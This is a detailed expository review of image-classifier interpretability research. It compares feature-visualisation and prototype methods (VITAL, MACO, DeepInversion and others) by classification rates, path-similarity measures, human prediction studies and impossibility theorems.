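|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% | 92.56% | 58.79 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00% | 29.90% | 55.20% | 35.76 |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% | 29.73% | 360.74 |
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% | 18.27% | 422.44 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11% | 92.23% | – |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images almost as often as real photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. DeepInversion did slightly better than VITAL by the classifier's own labels and by the Fréchet distance, but CLIP recognised fewer than half as many of its images. The Fréchet distance here uses features from ResNet-50 itself, so it favours methods that match those features.

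The low figures for MACO and Fourier are harder to interpret. Both methods maximise the class logit, so the classifier should recognise nearly all their images. Görgün and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features in the images cause it to misclassify them. However, Fel and colleagues found that other networks gave the intended label to 82% to 97% of MACO images made for ResNetV2. The networks and settings differed between the studies, and settings can have a large effect. Raising the resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels lowered the figure for MACO on ResNet-50 from 29.43% to 2.10%. On 90 hidden units, MACO and Fourier images also produced lower average activations than the top 50 photographs. This suggests that the searches were not maximising very well, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

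VITAL kept its advantage on four other networks, including two large vision transformers.

| Network | VITAL, target class | MACO, target class | VITAL, CLIP | MACO, CLIP | Real photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 99.97% | 66.07% | 63.53% | 7.20% | 65.66% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.93% | 9.20% | 58.70% | 9.33% | 70.64% |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.80% | 44.33% | 68.17% | 3.93% | 64.78% |
| ViT-L-32 | 89.60% | 24.87% | 55.97% | 17.53% | 65.83% |

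For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than the photographs. An image made by combining the activations of 50 photographs may show a class more plainly than an ordinary photograph does. In a map of ResNet-50's last hidden layer for five dog breeds, VITAL's images lay in the middle of each breed's cluster, where central examples lie. Averaging the reference photographs makes that position likely.

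#### The user studies

In the main study, 58 volunteers rated how well class images fitted a class name, rated how well images for hidden units fitted photographs that activate those units, and described class images in their own words. VITAL received far more ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5 than the other methods. The descriptions of its images were also closer to the true class names, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher as measured with a language model.

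In a second study, 42 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and judged which would activate a unit more. For four class outputs, they were right every time with images from VITAL or DeepInversion, 92.86% of the time with MACO images and 90.48% with Fourier images. For nine hidden units, they were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with Fourier. Fel and colleagues had used the same kind of test with 174 people and class outputs of three networks. In their study, MACO images helped more than Fourier images, which did not help significantly more than no image.

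These results are good evidence that people can recognise the class in VITAL's images, but weaker evidence about the classifier. Someone who recognises a hamburger can guess that covering it will lower the "hamburger" score, and they could learn the same thing from a photograph. The second study also used only four class outputs, which made it hard to distinguish between the better methods.

### Likeness to real images as the goal of the search

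Görgün and colleagues present VITAL as a better way to see what information a network uses. Their results show that the network's features retain a lot about how a class looks, because matching those features is enough to produce recognisable objects. This doesn't establish whether the class score depends on what we see in the image. VITAL searches for images that match real examples, so their likeness to those examples measures how well the search worked and cannot by itself show what the classifier responds to most.

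When VITAL visualises a class output, only the reference photographs determine which class the search draws. If someone gave it 50 photographs of a fruit that was not among the network's classes, the loss would still be well defined, and the search would still adjust the image to match that fruit's colours and parts. This would probably work to some extent, because the matching technique comes from style transfer, which applies the look of one picture to another.

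Three results in *VITAL* support this reading. First, its images get class scores close to those of real photographs. The classifier gave a probability of 0.8625 to real tigers, 0.8609 to VITAL's and 0.9984 to DeepInversion's. For Maltese dogs the figures were 0.9757, 0.9797 and 0.9989. These figures cover only two classes, but one would expect such scores from a method that matches ordinary photographs.

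Second, Görgün and colleagues contaminated the references with images from other classes.

| References | Classified as the target class | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 images of the class | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| with 5 images from other classes | 99.97% | 61.03% |
| with 10 images from other classes | 99.83% | 56.20% |
| with 20 images from other classes | 99.93% | 47.30% |

The pictures became less recognisable, but the classifier's labels hardly changed. So the references strongly affect what the pictures show, but much of that effect makes no difference to the label. A near-perfect classification rate doesn't mean the classifier needs every visible detail.

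Third, they weighted each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the class score. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the ordinary version showed the whole mushroom, while the weighted version showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spore print. If the estimates are right, the classifier makes little use of the stem, which appears in the ordinary version because agarics have stems. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between an image people understand and one faithful to the model's reasoning. The ordinary version is closer to a typical example, but the weighted one is probably more informative about the class score.

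### Controls that separate the prior from the classifier

An image prior is any model or statistic of real images that a method uses to keep its prototypes realistic. To find out whether a visible feature comes from the prior or the classifier, a researcher can keep one and change the other. Suppose the prototype of "lawn mower" shows grass. If the grass disappears when the same prior is used with a classifier trained on indoor photos of lawn mowers, it probably came from the first classifier. If it remains, the prior is the more likely source. Using the prior with a randomly weighted classifier would show how realistic the images become when the classifier has learned nothing, and running the prior with no classifier would show what images it produces on its own.

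Nguyen and colleagues ran a strong version of the first control in 2016. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's design, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 more containing the same images altered in one way. For one network they cut the images into quarters and reassembled them in random order, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. They used the same generator for all three networks, and it had been trained only on ordinary photographs.

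The prototypes followed the training images. Ordinary classes gave coherent objects with natural colours, while altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or blurred details. This is clear evidence that a generator doesn't make everything look normal. However, each altered class had an ordinary twin, so the network had to learn the alteration to tell the two apart. The test shows that a large difference can appear in the prototypes despite the generator's prior when the labels depend on that difference. It doesn't show that a small fault would appear, and the example with the leaves suggests that it might not.

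The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports a test closer to our question about typical examples. Some of the generator's prototypes were not canonical pictures of their class. The prototype for a dog class, for example, might show patches of fur instead of a dog standing on four legs. To see why, Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes, moved the canonical photographs of each into a new class, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The prototypes for the new classes were canonical, such as a whole school bus with wheels and windows, while those for the original classes, which kept the other photographs, were still non-canonical.

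Canonical photographs were rare in the original classes: 2% for school bus, 3% for tabby cat, 4% for Irish terrier, 6% for hartebeest and 18% for cup. In five classes that often gave canonical prototypes, the share ranged from 19% for joystick to 49% for brambling. Both groups used the same generator, so the difference in their prototypes must come from the classifier and, through it, from the training photographs. A prototype made with this generator therefore carries some information about what is common in a class. However, the gap between cup and joystick is too small to suggest a threshold, and the researchers judged by eye which pictures were canonical.

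Their closest experiment to the random-weights control was to make prototypes throughout a network's training. The images were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose during the first 200,000 training steps. Prototypes for the "swimming trunks" output initially showed people against a blue ocean, and the clothing appeared only at around 300,000 steps. Because the generator was fixed, that change must have come from the classifier.

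Two networks trained on only 10% and 25% of ImageNet memorised their training images and reached 20.2% and 31.5% accuracy on new ones, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary network. Their prototypes looked worse than the ordinary network's but were still recognisable. A weak classifier can evidently still guide the generator to the right kind of object, so a recognisable prototype is poor evidence of a good classifier. A fully random network would give a cleaner baseline, because even a poorly trained one has learned something about the classes.

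*Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* suggests what the prior in a text-guided diffusion model can do without the classifier. A language model wrote ten prompts per class, and Stable Diffusion generated one image from each, with no classifier guiding it. The study then labelled real ImageNet photographs by comparing their CLIP features with the average features of each class's generated images. Depending on the version of CLIP, 39% to 60% of the labels were correct, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. A diffusion model that starts from a class name can therefore supply much of the class's appearance by itself.

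The language model can also describe the wrong class. For "boxer", a dog breed in one of the study's other datasets, it might describe a muscular man in red gloves, and the diffusion model might draw him. If the gradient of a dog classifier then turned the man into a dog, the dog would clearly have come from the classifier, though its pose and the background could still come from the diffusion model.

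## Does the network process a prototype as it processes real images?

A dog prototype gets a high "dog" score because the search raised that score, but we can't tell from the score how the network arrived at it. The network might respond to paws and fur in its middle layers, as it does with photographs of dogs, or it might reach the same score through units that those photographs hardly activate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this by comparing the activations that prototypes and real images produce inside the network, which doesn't require judging how the prototypes look.

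The argument starts from the parts that members of a class share, such as the paws of cats or the wings of aeroplanes. If a network has units that respond to paws, photographs of cats should activate them, and so should a good cat prototype. Researchers often present feature visualisations as explanations of how a network processes ordinary pictures, but a prototype can't explain this if the network processes it differently.

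### Path similarity

Path similarity measures how alike two images' activations are, layer by layer. For a layer with $n$ units, rank the units from least to most active for image $x$, do the same for image $y$, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of unit $i$. If there are no ties, the rank correlation at layer $\ell$ is

$$\rho_\ell(x,y)=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

As with the earlier rank correlations, 1 means identical orders and 0 unrelated ones, and a reversed order gives −1.

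Photographs of quite different things still share edges, colours and skies, so the raw correlation is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues rescale it with two baselines: the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $\bar\rho_{\text{same}}$, and between photographs of different classes, $\bar\rho_{\text{diff}}$. If $\bar\rho_{\text{proto}}$ is the average correlation between prototypes and photographs of their own class, the rescaled similarity is

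$$s_\ell=\frac{\bar\rho_{\text{proto}}-\bar\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\bar\rho_{\text{same}}-\bar\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here is an invented layer with five units.

| Unit responds to | Cat photo 1 | Cat photo 2 | Aeroplane photo | Cat prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paws | 8 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| whiskers | 6 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| fur | 5 | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| wings | 0 | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| sky | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and the aeroplane has a correlation of −0.9 with each of them. The prototype's correlations with the cats are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3, so its rescaled similarity is (0.3 + 0.9)/(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.75. This is below 1 mainly because the wing unit responds strongly to the prototype and the whisker unit responds weakly.

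The prototype's activations are several times larger than those of the photographs, but this doesn't affect the result because the correlation uses only ranks. A rescaled value of 0 means that the prototype resembles the cat photographs as much as photographs of other classes do, so it can still have something in common with them.

### Results for Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to class outputs of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten prototypes for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They compared these with validation photographs that the network classified correctly. Rank correlations are slow to compute for large layers, and the largest of the 138 layers and sub-layers has 802,816 values. Comparing all the validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so even within the ten classes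 they computed only a sample of the comparisons.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the prototypes were no more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of other classes were. Their similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and linear correlation, showed the same pattern.

The middle layers matter most for this question. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a prototype may differ from photographs in its edges and textures, which the early layers respond to. But *Feature Visualization* describes units deeper in the network as responding to parts of objects, and a cat prototype should activate those units much as a real cat does. The rise in similarity in the last layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search increases the class output and the layers just before it have to produce that output. Model metamers had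 already shown that an image can match a photograph's late activations and still look like noise.

Evidence from the early layers is weaker for a different reason. These layers respond to things that most photographs contain, so their activations for two cats may be hardly more alike than those for a cat and an aeroplane. If the baselines are 0.42 and 0.40, a prototype with a correlation of 0.39 gets a rescaled value of −0.5, and one with 0.43 gets 1.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers, which removes the worst of this instability. Even so, a value of 0 in an early layer may reflect a very small difference in activations.

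Geirhos and colleagues tested whether prototypes score badly simply because they are unlike anything in the training data. They recomputed both baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but networks' accuracy is roughly 10% to 15% lower on it. NINCO contains only things that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than prototypes were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an ordinary shift in the data can't explain the prototypes' poor scores, unless prototypes are even further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

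This control is weaker than it seems because it compares one NINCO photograph with another. Two photographs of the same object can activate the same units even if the object is unfamiliar to the network. Prototypes, however, are compared with photographs, which are a different kind of image. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer test. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the low values would be a general effect of unusual pictures rather than specific to activation maximisation.

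Geirhos and colleagues say that top-scoring examples would pass the test because they are natural images and the network processes them like other natural images. They argue this from definition and did not measure it, but they are probably right about most of these examples. Like the top-scoring lemon, a top-scoring photograph is extreme only in what raises its score, so most of its activations should fall in the usual order.

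Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its prototypes no longer reflect its behaviour on real images. The path experiment is more relevant to ordinary use because it used a network nobody had tampered with. But it covers only one network and one way of making prototypes, and Geirhos and colleagues note that other networks might give different results.

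### Activation strength and silent units

Since rank correlation ignores the size of activations, a prototype could have perfect path similarity and still produce far larger activations than any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues report that feature visualisations usually produce substantially larger activations than natural images. They describe a "large gap" for hidden units in a ResNet-50 but don't quantify it. In a robust ResNet-50, the two activation ranges were closer, and a photograph activated some units slightly more than the visualisation did. This fits the earlier results on robust training.

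However, the gap isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the search as well as the unit. In tests by Görgün and colleagues, MACO and Fourier images activated hidden units less than the top photographs did.

A large activation matters because training fits the network to the range of activations that training images produce. The extreme case is a silent unit, which no training image activates. As with the faint pattern $x_4$ in the lemon example, training doesn't correct the weights leading out of such a unit, but those weights will change the class score if a prototype activates the unit.

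Silent units could also lower path similarity. If 1% of a layer's units are silent for photographs but become the most active units for a prototype, and the other units keep their order, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.94. But the published version of *Don't trust your eyes* does not report how many units in Inception-V1 are silent, or attribute its result to them.

### A reply from a different search

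Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, responded to the preprint that Geirhos and colleagues had posted in 2023. They agree that a prototype should activate the network as photographs do, and they argue that a better search can achieve this. Their method also maximises a class logit:

1. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the network gives every class roughly the same probability.
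2. Transform the image at random, by changing its size by up to 30%, rotating it by up to 180 degrees and shifting it by up to half its width and height.
3. Change the pixels to raise the class logit, with a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 512 steps in all.

The transformations are far stronger than those in *Feature Visualization*, which rotated images by at most 5 degrees. Tagade and Rumbelow also optimise the pixels directly, because they found the Fourier parameterisation produced images that don't represent the class well. Since they changed several parts of the search at once, their results don't show how much each change contributed.

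The researchers tested 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes in ResNet-18 and Inception-V1. For each class, they took 100 photographs and averaged each unit's activation across them. They then correlated this average with the activations for the prototype, for each of the same 100 photographs, and for 100 photographs from other classes. The table gives the mean correlations over all layers and the rescaled value calculated from those means.

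| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Prototype, rescaled | 1.4 | 1.6 |

For ResNet-18, the rescaled value is (0.54 − 0.41)/(0.50 − 0.41), or about 1.4. The published correlations have only two decimals, so the value could be anything from 1.3 to 1.6. On this measure, the prototypes resembled their class more than real photographs of that class did.

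Tagade and Rumbelow had set a stricter condition. In every layer, the prototype should correlate with the class average at least as well as any single photograph of the class does. By their count, this held in 38 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 layers of Inception-V1.

They also measured the plain distance between activations, which does depend on their size. The prototypes were closer to the class average than the photographs were in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1. So these prototypes can't have had wildly excessive activations throughout the network, although the class logit should be high because the search maximises it.

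The most direct comparison between the two searches uses three example classes in ResNet-18. Prototypes made with Lucent, a software library that implements the method from *Feature Visualization*, had average correlations of 0.33 for "mosquito net", 0.22 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.31 for "flute", all below the average of 0.41 for photographs of other classes. The new prototypes had 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. Three examples picked for illustration are a small sample, but the differences are large, and both sets were made for the same network.

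### What does a value above 1 mean?

*Prototype Generation* claims in its abstract that its method leads to "natural activation paths". A value of 1.4 is odd support for that claim, because a typical photograph has a value of about 1.

Prototypes can exceed 1 because every photograph has quirks, such as an unusual pose or a chair in the background, and averaging 100 photographs removes most of them. An image with fewer quirks than a photograph will therefore be closer to the average. For example, a layer might have three units that respond to fur on the left, in the middle and on the right of the picture, and three that respond to wheels in the same places. In each of three photographs, a cat fills two of the three places. The fur units have activations of 8, 8 and 0 in the first photograph, 8, 0 and 8 in the second, and 0, 8 and 8 in the third. The wheel units always have an activation of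 1. The average activation of each fur unit is 5.3.

If tied units share their average rank, each cat photograph has a correlation of 0.32 with the class average. A photograph of a car, with wheels in two places and the fur units at 1, has a correlation of −0.32. A picture of only fur, with all three fur units equally active, has a correlation of 1 and a rescaled value of 2.1, although it doesn't show a cat. Real layers have many more units and less tidy activations, but the example suggests how an image with class features spread evenly across it could correlate more strongly with the class average than any photograph of the class does. Random shifts of up to half the image and rotations of up to 180 degrees might well encourage such a spread.

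Geirhos and colleagues compared prototypes with single photographs, but a prototype that resembles the class average would still have an advantage, because it lacks the quirks of an individual photograph. Suppose that each photograph's quirks are independent and that each photograph has a correlation of 0.50 with the class average. Two photographs then have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, while an image with no quirks has a correlation of 0.50 with every photograph. An average-like prototype can therefore exceed the similarity between photographs of the same class, which Geirhos and colleagues describe as an upper bound for prototypes.

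Under the same model, the variance that comes from quirks needs to fall by only about a fifth to raise ResNet-18's correlation from 0.50 to 0.54, so the prototypes were still far from the class average. The rescaled value of 1.4 looks large because the two baselines differ by only 0.09. Tagade and Rumbelow's unscaled plots show that the three kinds of image were close together through most of the network and separated strongly only near the end.

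A typical photograph is not closer to the average than all the others, as the example with 100 features showed, so only an unusual image can meet Tagade and Rumbelow's strict condition. The condition suits a prototype meant to summarise a class, but meeting it can't show that the network processes the prototype as it processes an ordinary photograph. VITAL's images, made by matching averaged activations, would presumably also do well on such a test.

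A further problem is that Tagade and Rumbelow chose their transformations using the same kind of correlation they used to evaluate the method. They tried 125 combinations on the "goldfish" class in ResNet-18 and kept the one whose prototype correlated best with the average activations of 100 goldfish photographs. This is less circular than it might be, because goldfish was not among the 11 test classes and the settings also worked for Inception-V1. The five best combinations had correlations between 0.560 and 0.564, so the result doesn't depend on one particular combination. Still, they chose the settings to produce high path similarity, so a high score is poor independent evidence that the prototypes are faithful to the network.

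One flaw has the opposite effect. Each photograph, unlike the prototype, was part of the average it was compared with, which raised its correlation slightly. In the simple model, leaving each photograph out of its own average would lower the photographs' correlation from 0.50 to about 0.485 and raise the prototypes' rescaled value from 1.4 to about 1.7.

The reply therefore shows that the low similarity Geirhos and colleagues found is not an inevitable result of maximising a class logit, since another search on the same network gave prototypes with much higher similarity. However, the averages don't show whether those prototypes follow the same route through the network as a typical photograph.

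### A fairer test

A fairer test would correlate the network's response to each photograph in a class with its average response to the others, then rank the prototype among the photographs by the same measure. If the prototype ranks below nearly every photograph, the network processes it unlike members of the class, and if it ranks above nearly every photograph, it is more average than real members are. Only a rank well inside the range would support the claim that its path is natural. The researcher should choose the search settings beforehand by another criterion, such as whether a second classifier recognises the images, and should run both searches on the same classes and networks.

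The test also needs a control for features spread across the image, such as a collage of small patches cut from photographs of the class and arranged at random. If the collage scores as well as the prototype, a high score doesn't require a coherent object. Averaging each channel over all positions before ranking would show how much of the similarity depends on where features occur.

Even a prototype that passed the test could mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose the "cow" output responds only to the grass, but the prototype shows a realistic cow in a field. The prototype would activate the cow-related units as photographs do. It would pass even though those units don't affect the score, because rank correlation counts every unit in a layer equally. The researcher could instead multiply each activation by the gradient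 of the class logit with respect to it, which estimates the unit's contribution to the score, and compare those products. The cow-related units would then have values near 0 for both the photographs and the prototype, and the units with large values would be the ones that respond to grass.

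## Which helps people more to predict what a network responds to?

If a classifier responds only to grass but its cow prototype looks like a cow, anyone who trusts the prototype will wrongly predict a high score for a cow on a beach. Researchers measure how informative images are by showing people some that strongly activate a unit, then asking them to predict how the unit will respond to new ones. Most of these experiments tested channels inside a network rather than class outputs, and their real images were top-scoring examples for a channel, not typical members of a class.

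### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such experiment on a network's intermediate layers. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one that activated a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly and one from the bottom of that channel's activation range. Nine reference images with very high activations appeared on one side of the screen, and nine with very low activations on the other. The participant picked the photograph that belonged with the high group, a choice that random guessing would get right half the time. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and learned the right answer.

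The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. To choose the photographs, Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by the channel's average activation. The references for high activation came from roughly the top hundred, and the photograph that participants had to pick came from ranks 91 to 110. The researchers chose such extreme images to estimate the most that either kind of reference could help.

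The first experiment had ten participants familiar with convolutional networks and covered 45 channels. The second had ten experts and 13 lay people, covered 80 channels, and varied how many reference images people saw. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the main comparison online with 260 people.

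| Experiment | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| First, nine high and nine low references | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second, nine high and nine low references | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second, one high reference only | 73 ± 4% | 65 ± 5% |
| Online, nine high and nine low references | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

The ranges extend two standard errors on either side. Without any reference images, people in the first experiment did little better than chance, so the synthetic images were clearly informative, though less so than the photographs. If people either knew the answer or guessed, 92% correct with photographs means that they knew it in 84% of trials, and 82% correct with synthetic images means that they knew it in 64%. The same calculation gives 68% and 30% for the online experiment.

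The direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Accuracy with photographs hardly changed between the first two experiments, but accuracy with synthetic images fell by ten points. The screen layout was the same in both experiments, but the channels and participants were different, and either could explain the drop.

In the first experiment, people were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly, and they reported high confidence more often. Experts did no better than lay people in the second experiment (p = 0.44), though a group of 23 is too small to rule out a modest difference. It also made little difference whether the researchers drew channels at random or picked ones that looked easy to interpret, which counts against the suspicion that published examples of feature visualisation are unusually good.

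The advantage of photographs did not hold for every channel. For one channel, four of ten people were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs, but for another, these figures were reversed.

The synthetic images produced activations about ten times as large as the photographs did, which might have made the synthetic images less relevant to the test. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once the activations matched those from the photographs, but the resulting images had too little contrast and meaningful content to be usable.

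### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A photograph doesn't show which of its parts a channel responds to, while a synthetic image should contain only features that raise the activation. Supporters of synthetic images can reasonably object that this test doesn't measure that advantage, because a person choosing between a dog and a teapot doesn't need to know which part of the dog matters.

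Zimmermann and colleagues designed their main 2021 experiment to give synthetic images a chance to show this advantage. It used 18 channels of Inception-V1 and the same kind of task as the later MACO and VITAL studies. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each partly covered by a square 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the image's width. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more.

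Each of five groups had 50 online participants and saw different references:

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthetic images, or nine photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

All four kinds of reference helped significantly, but none helped significantly more than another. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online groups, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

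Simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch of the picture. People who saw synthetic images therefore scored only about four percentage points higher than the first rule, which assumes that channels respond to objects.

The blurred photographs make me doubt that the tie is a partial success for synthetic images, even though synthetic images matched photographs once the task required people to locate the feature.

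The images with one sharp patch showed directly which part mattered most to the channel, yet they gave no advantage. Perhaps the task was too hard for any reference to help much. In many trials the two squares had fairly similar effects, and people did better when the difference was larger. A test with only clear differences would better show which references isolate a feature.

### Are newer networks easier to predict?

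Both studies used Inception-V1, a network from 2014, and researchers had developed the method from *Feature Visualization* largely on that network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) therefore repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks, ranging from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. For each network and each kind of reference, 63 people judged 84 randomly chosen units, and 30 people saw each unit.

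With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Their accuracy was no higher for larger networks or those trained on more data, and it was slightly lower for the newest designs than for Inception-V1. People did better with photographs than with synthetic images in all seven networks where the researchers tested both. The researchers left out synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they trusted.

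A poorly tuned search can't easily explain this result. The researchers adjusted the search for each unit and required the synthetic images to activate it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They also included a robust ResNet-50, whose synthetic images look clearer. As expected, these helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

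People were also worse at judging whether their own answers were correct when they saw synthetic images. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones for almost every network with photographs, but for at most two networks with synthetic images.

The most serious limitation is that, with both kinds of reference, people mostly learned to recognise images at the extremes of activation. The researchers made the task harder for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP. They kept the same references but took the strongly activating test photograph from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Such a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99 out of 100 others, but accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and dropped close to chance with synthetic images.

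The activations Zimmermann and colleagues plotted formed a single smooth hump, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes it less likely that the less extreme photographs activated the unit for an entirely different reason from the most extreme ones, although a single hump can still contain images that activate a unit for several reasons.

### Finding the answer by elimination

Some of Borowski's participants mentioned a shortcut. If one photograph obviously belongs with the low references, the other must be the answer, whatever the high references show. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They took trials from the 2023 study and replaced the high references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Without the shortcut, people should have been right 50% of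 the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

ResNet-50 had a higher 2023 score than ViT-B/32 (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 scored further above its own baseline. How the baselines affect the comparison between photographs and synthetic images is less clear, because Colin and colleagues ran the control only with photographs. A low group of photographs may be easier to recognise than a low group of synthetic images, and this could account for part of the gap. It can't account for all of it, because photographs still led by about eight points when Borowski's participants saw a single high reference and no low ones.

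Colin and colleagues avoided the shortcut in their own experiment by removing the second choice. People saw one new photograph and clicked where they thought a feature was present. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, they scored 86 on the features of an ordinary supervised transformer and 71 on those of DINOv2, a newer model trained without labels. People located DINOv2's features less accurately than those of any of the other five models. Yet average confidence was highest for DINOv2 when people described the features in words, so confidence is weak evidence that someone has understood a set of images.

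This experiment doesn't show which kind of image helped, because every participant saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs, and maps of where the feature was present in them. I wish one kind had been left out for some participants, which would have been easy to do.

### From hidden units to classes

The evidence doesn't yet show that photographs are also better than class prototypes for predicting class scores. Simply repeating the experiment with class outputs wouldn't help. People depend on the references to predict a hidden channel's response because the channel has no name, but a class output has one. Anyone asked which of two photographs gets a higher "ladybug" score will pick the one with a ladybug, with or without references.

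The harder version of the task doesn't transfer easily either. An ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so if the classifier ranks most ladybugs above everything else, a photograph at the 99th percentile of the "ladybug" score will probably not show a ladybug. To test whether reference images help beyond the class name, researchers would have to show people two ladybug photographs and ask which scores higher. A prototype with a prominent leaf might then help, if the classifier relies on leaves.

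The studies of MACO (Fel and colleagues) and VITAL (Görgün and colleagues) did test class outputs, using the task with covered patches, but they compared synthetic images only with one another or with no image, not with photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also presents the MACO study, reports that people's success depended on the network as well as on the kind of image.

The experiments in which photographs helped people more than synthetic images tested only one family of synthetic images, those from *Feature Visualization*. MACO images helped people more than that family did on class outputs, which suggests that the method matters and that newer methods might narrow the gap.

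The comparison also puts synthetic images at a disadvantage. The test images and the real references were all photographs from ImageNet, so people had to recognise a synthetic image's features in a different kind of picture. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because the purpose is to explain how a network treats natural images. That seems reasonable for everyday use. But someone looking for faults may want to predict the score of a cow cut out of its background, and photographs in which every cow stands on grass might not prepare them well for that.

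None of these experiments used references chosen for being typical, whether by human ratings or any other rule. The sharp fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile is a reason to try them. Ordinary members of a class might teach people more about ordinary scores than extreme members do, though people would probably need to see both high and low scorers to learn what makes the difference.

### Two functions with the same maximum

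The experiments show how much synthetic images help on average. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether there are any guarantees. If someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest possible activations, and knows both values, can they predict its activation for another image?

People who know a network's highest and lowest points can always guess the value halfway between the two and never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem proves that no other method using this information can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any method, there is a network with exactly the same highest and lowest points on which the worst error is at least half the range.

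Two small networks show why. Each takes a fruit's yellowness, from 0 to 1, as its only input and outputs a score from 0 to 1.

| Yellowness | Score from network A | Score from network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each network's score, plotted against yellowness from 0 to 1, follows two straight lines that meet at a bend, which is at 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Network A responds strongly only to fruit that is almost pure yellow, while B responds to a trace of yellow. Their prototypes are identical because both networks score highest at a yellowness of 1. Someone who sees only the prototype, the lowest-scoring fruit and their scores can't tell the networks apart. For a half-yellow fruit, a guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.44 for both networks, and any other guess is further off for one of them. Moving the bends closer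 to the ends brings this error as close to 0.5 as we like.

A second theorem shows that there is also no guarantee of predicting whether the new activation is closer to the highest value or to the lowest. Geirhos and colleagues liken this easier question to the task in Borowski's experiment. The half-yellow fruit, for example, produces an activation near the lowest value for A and near the highest for B.

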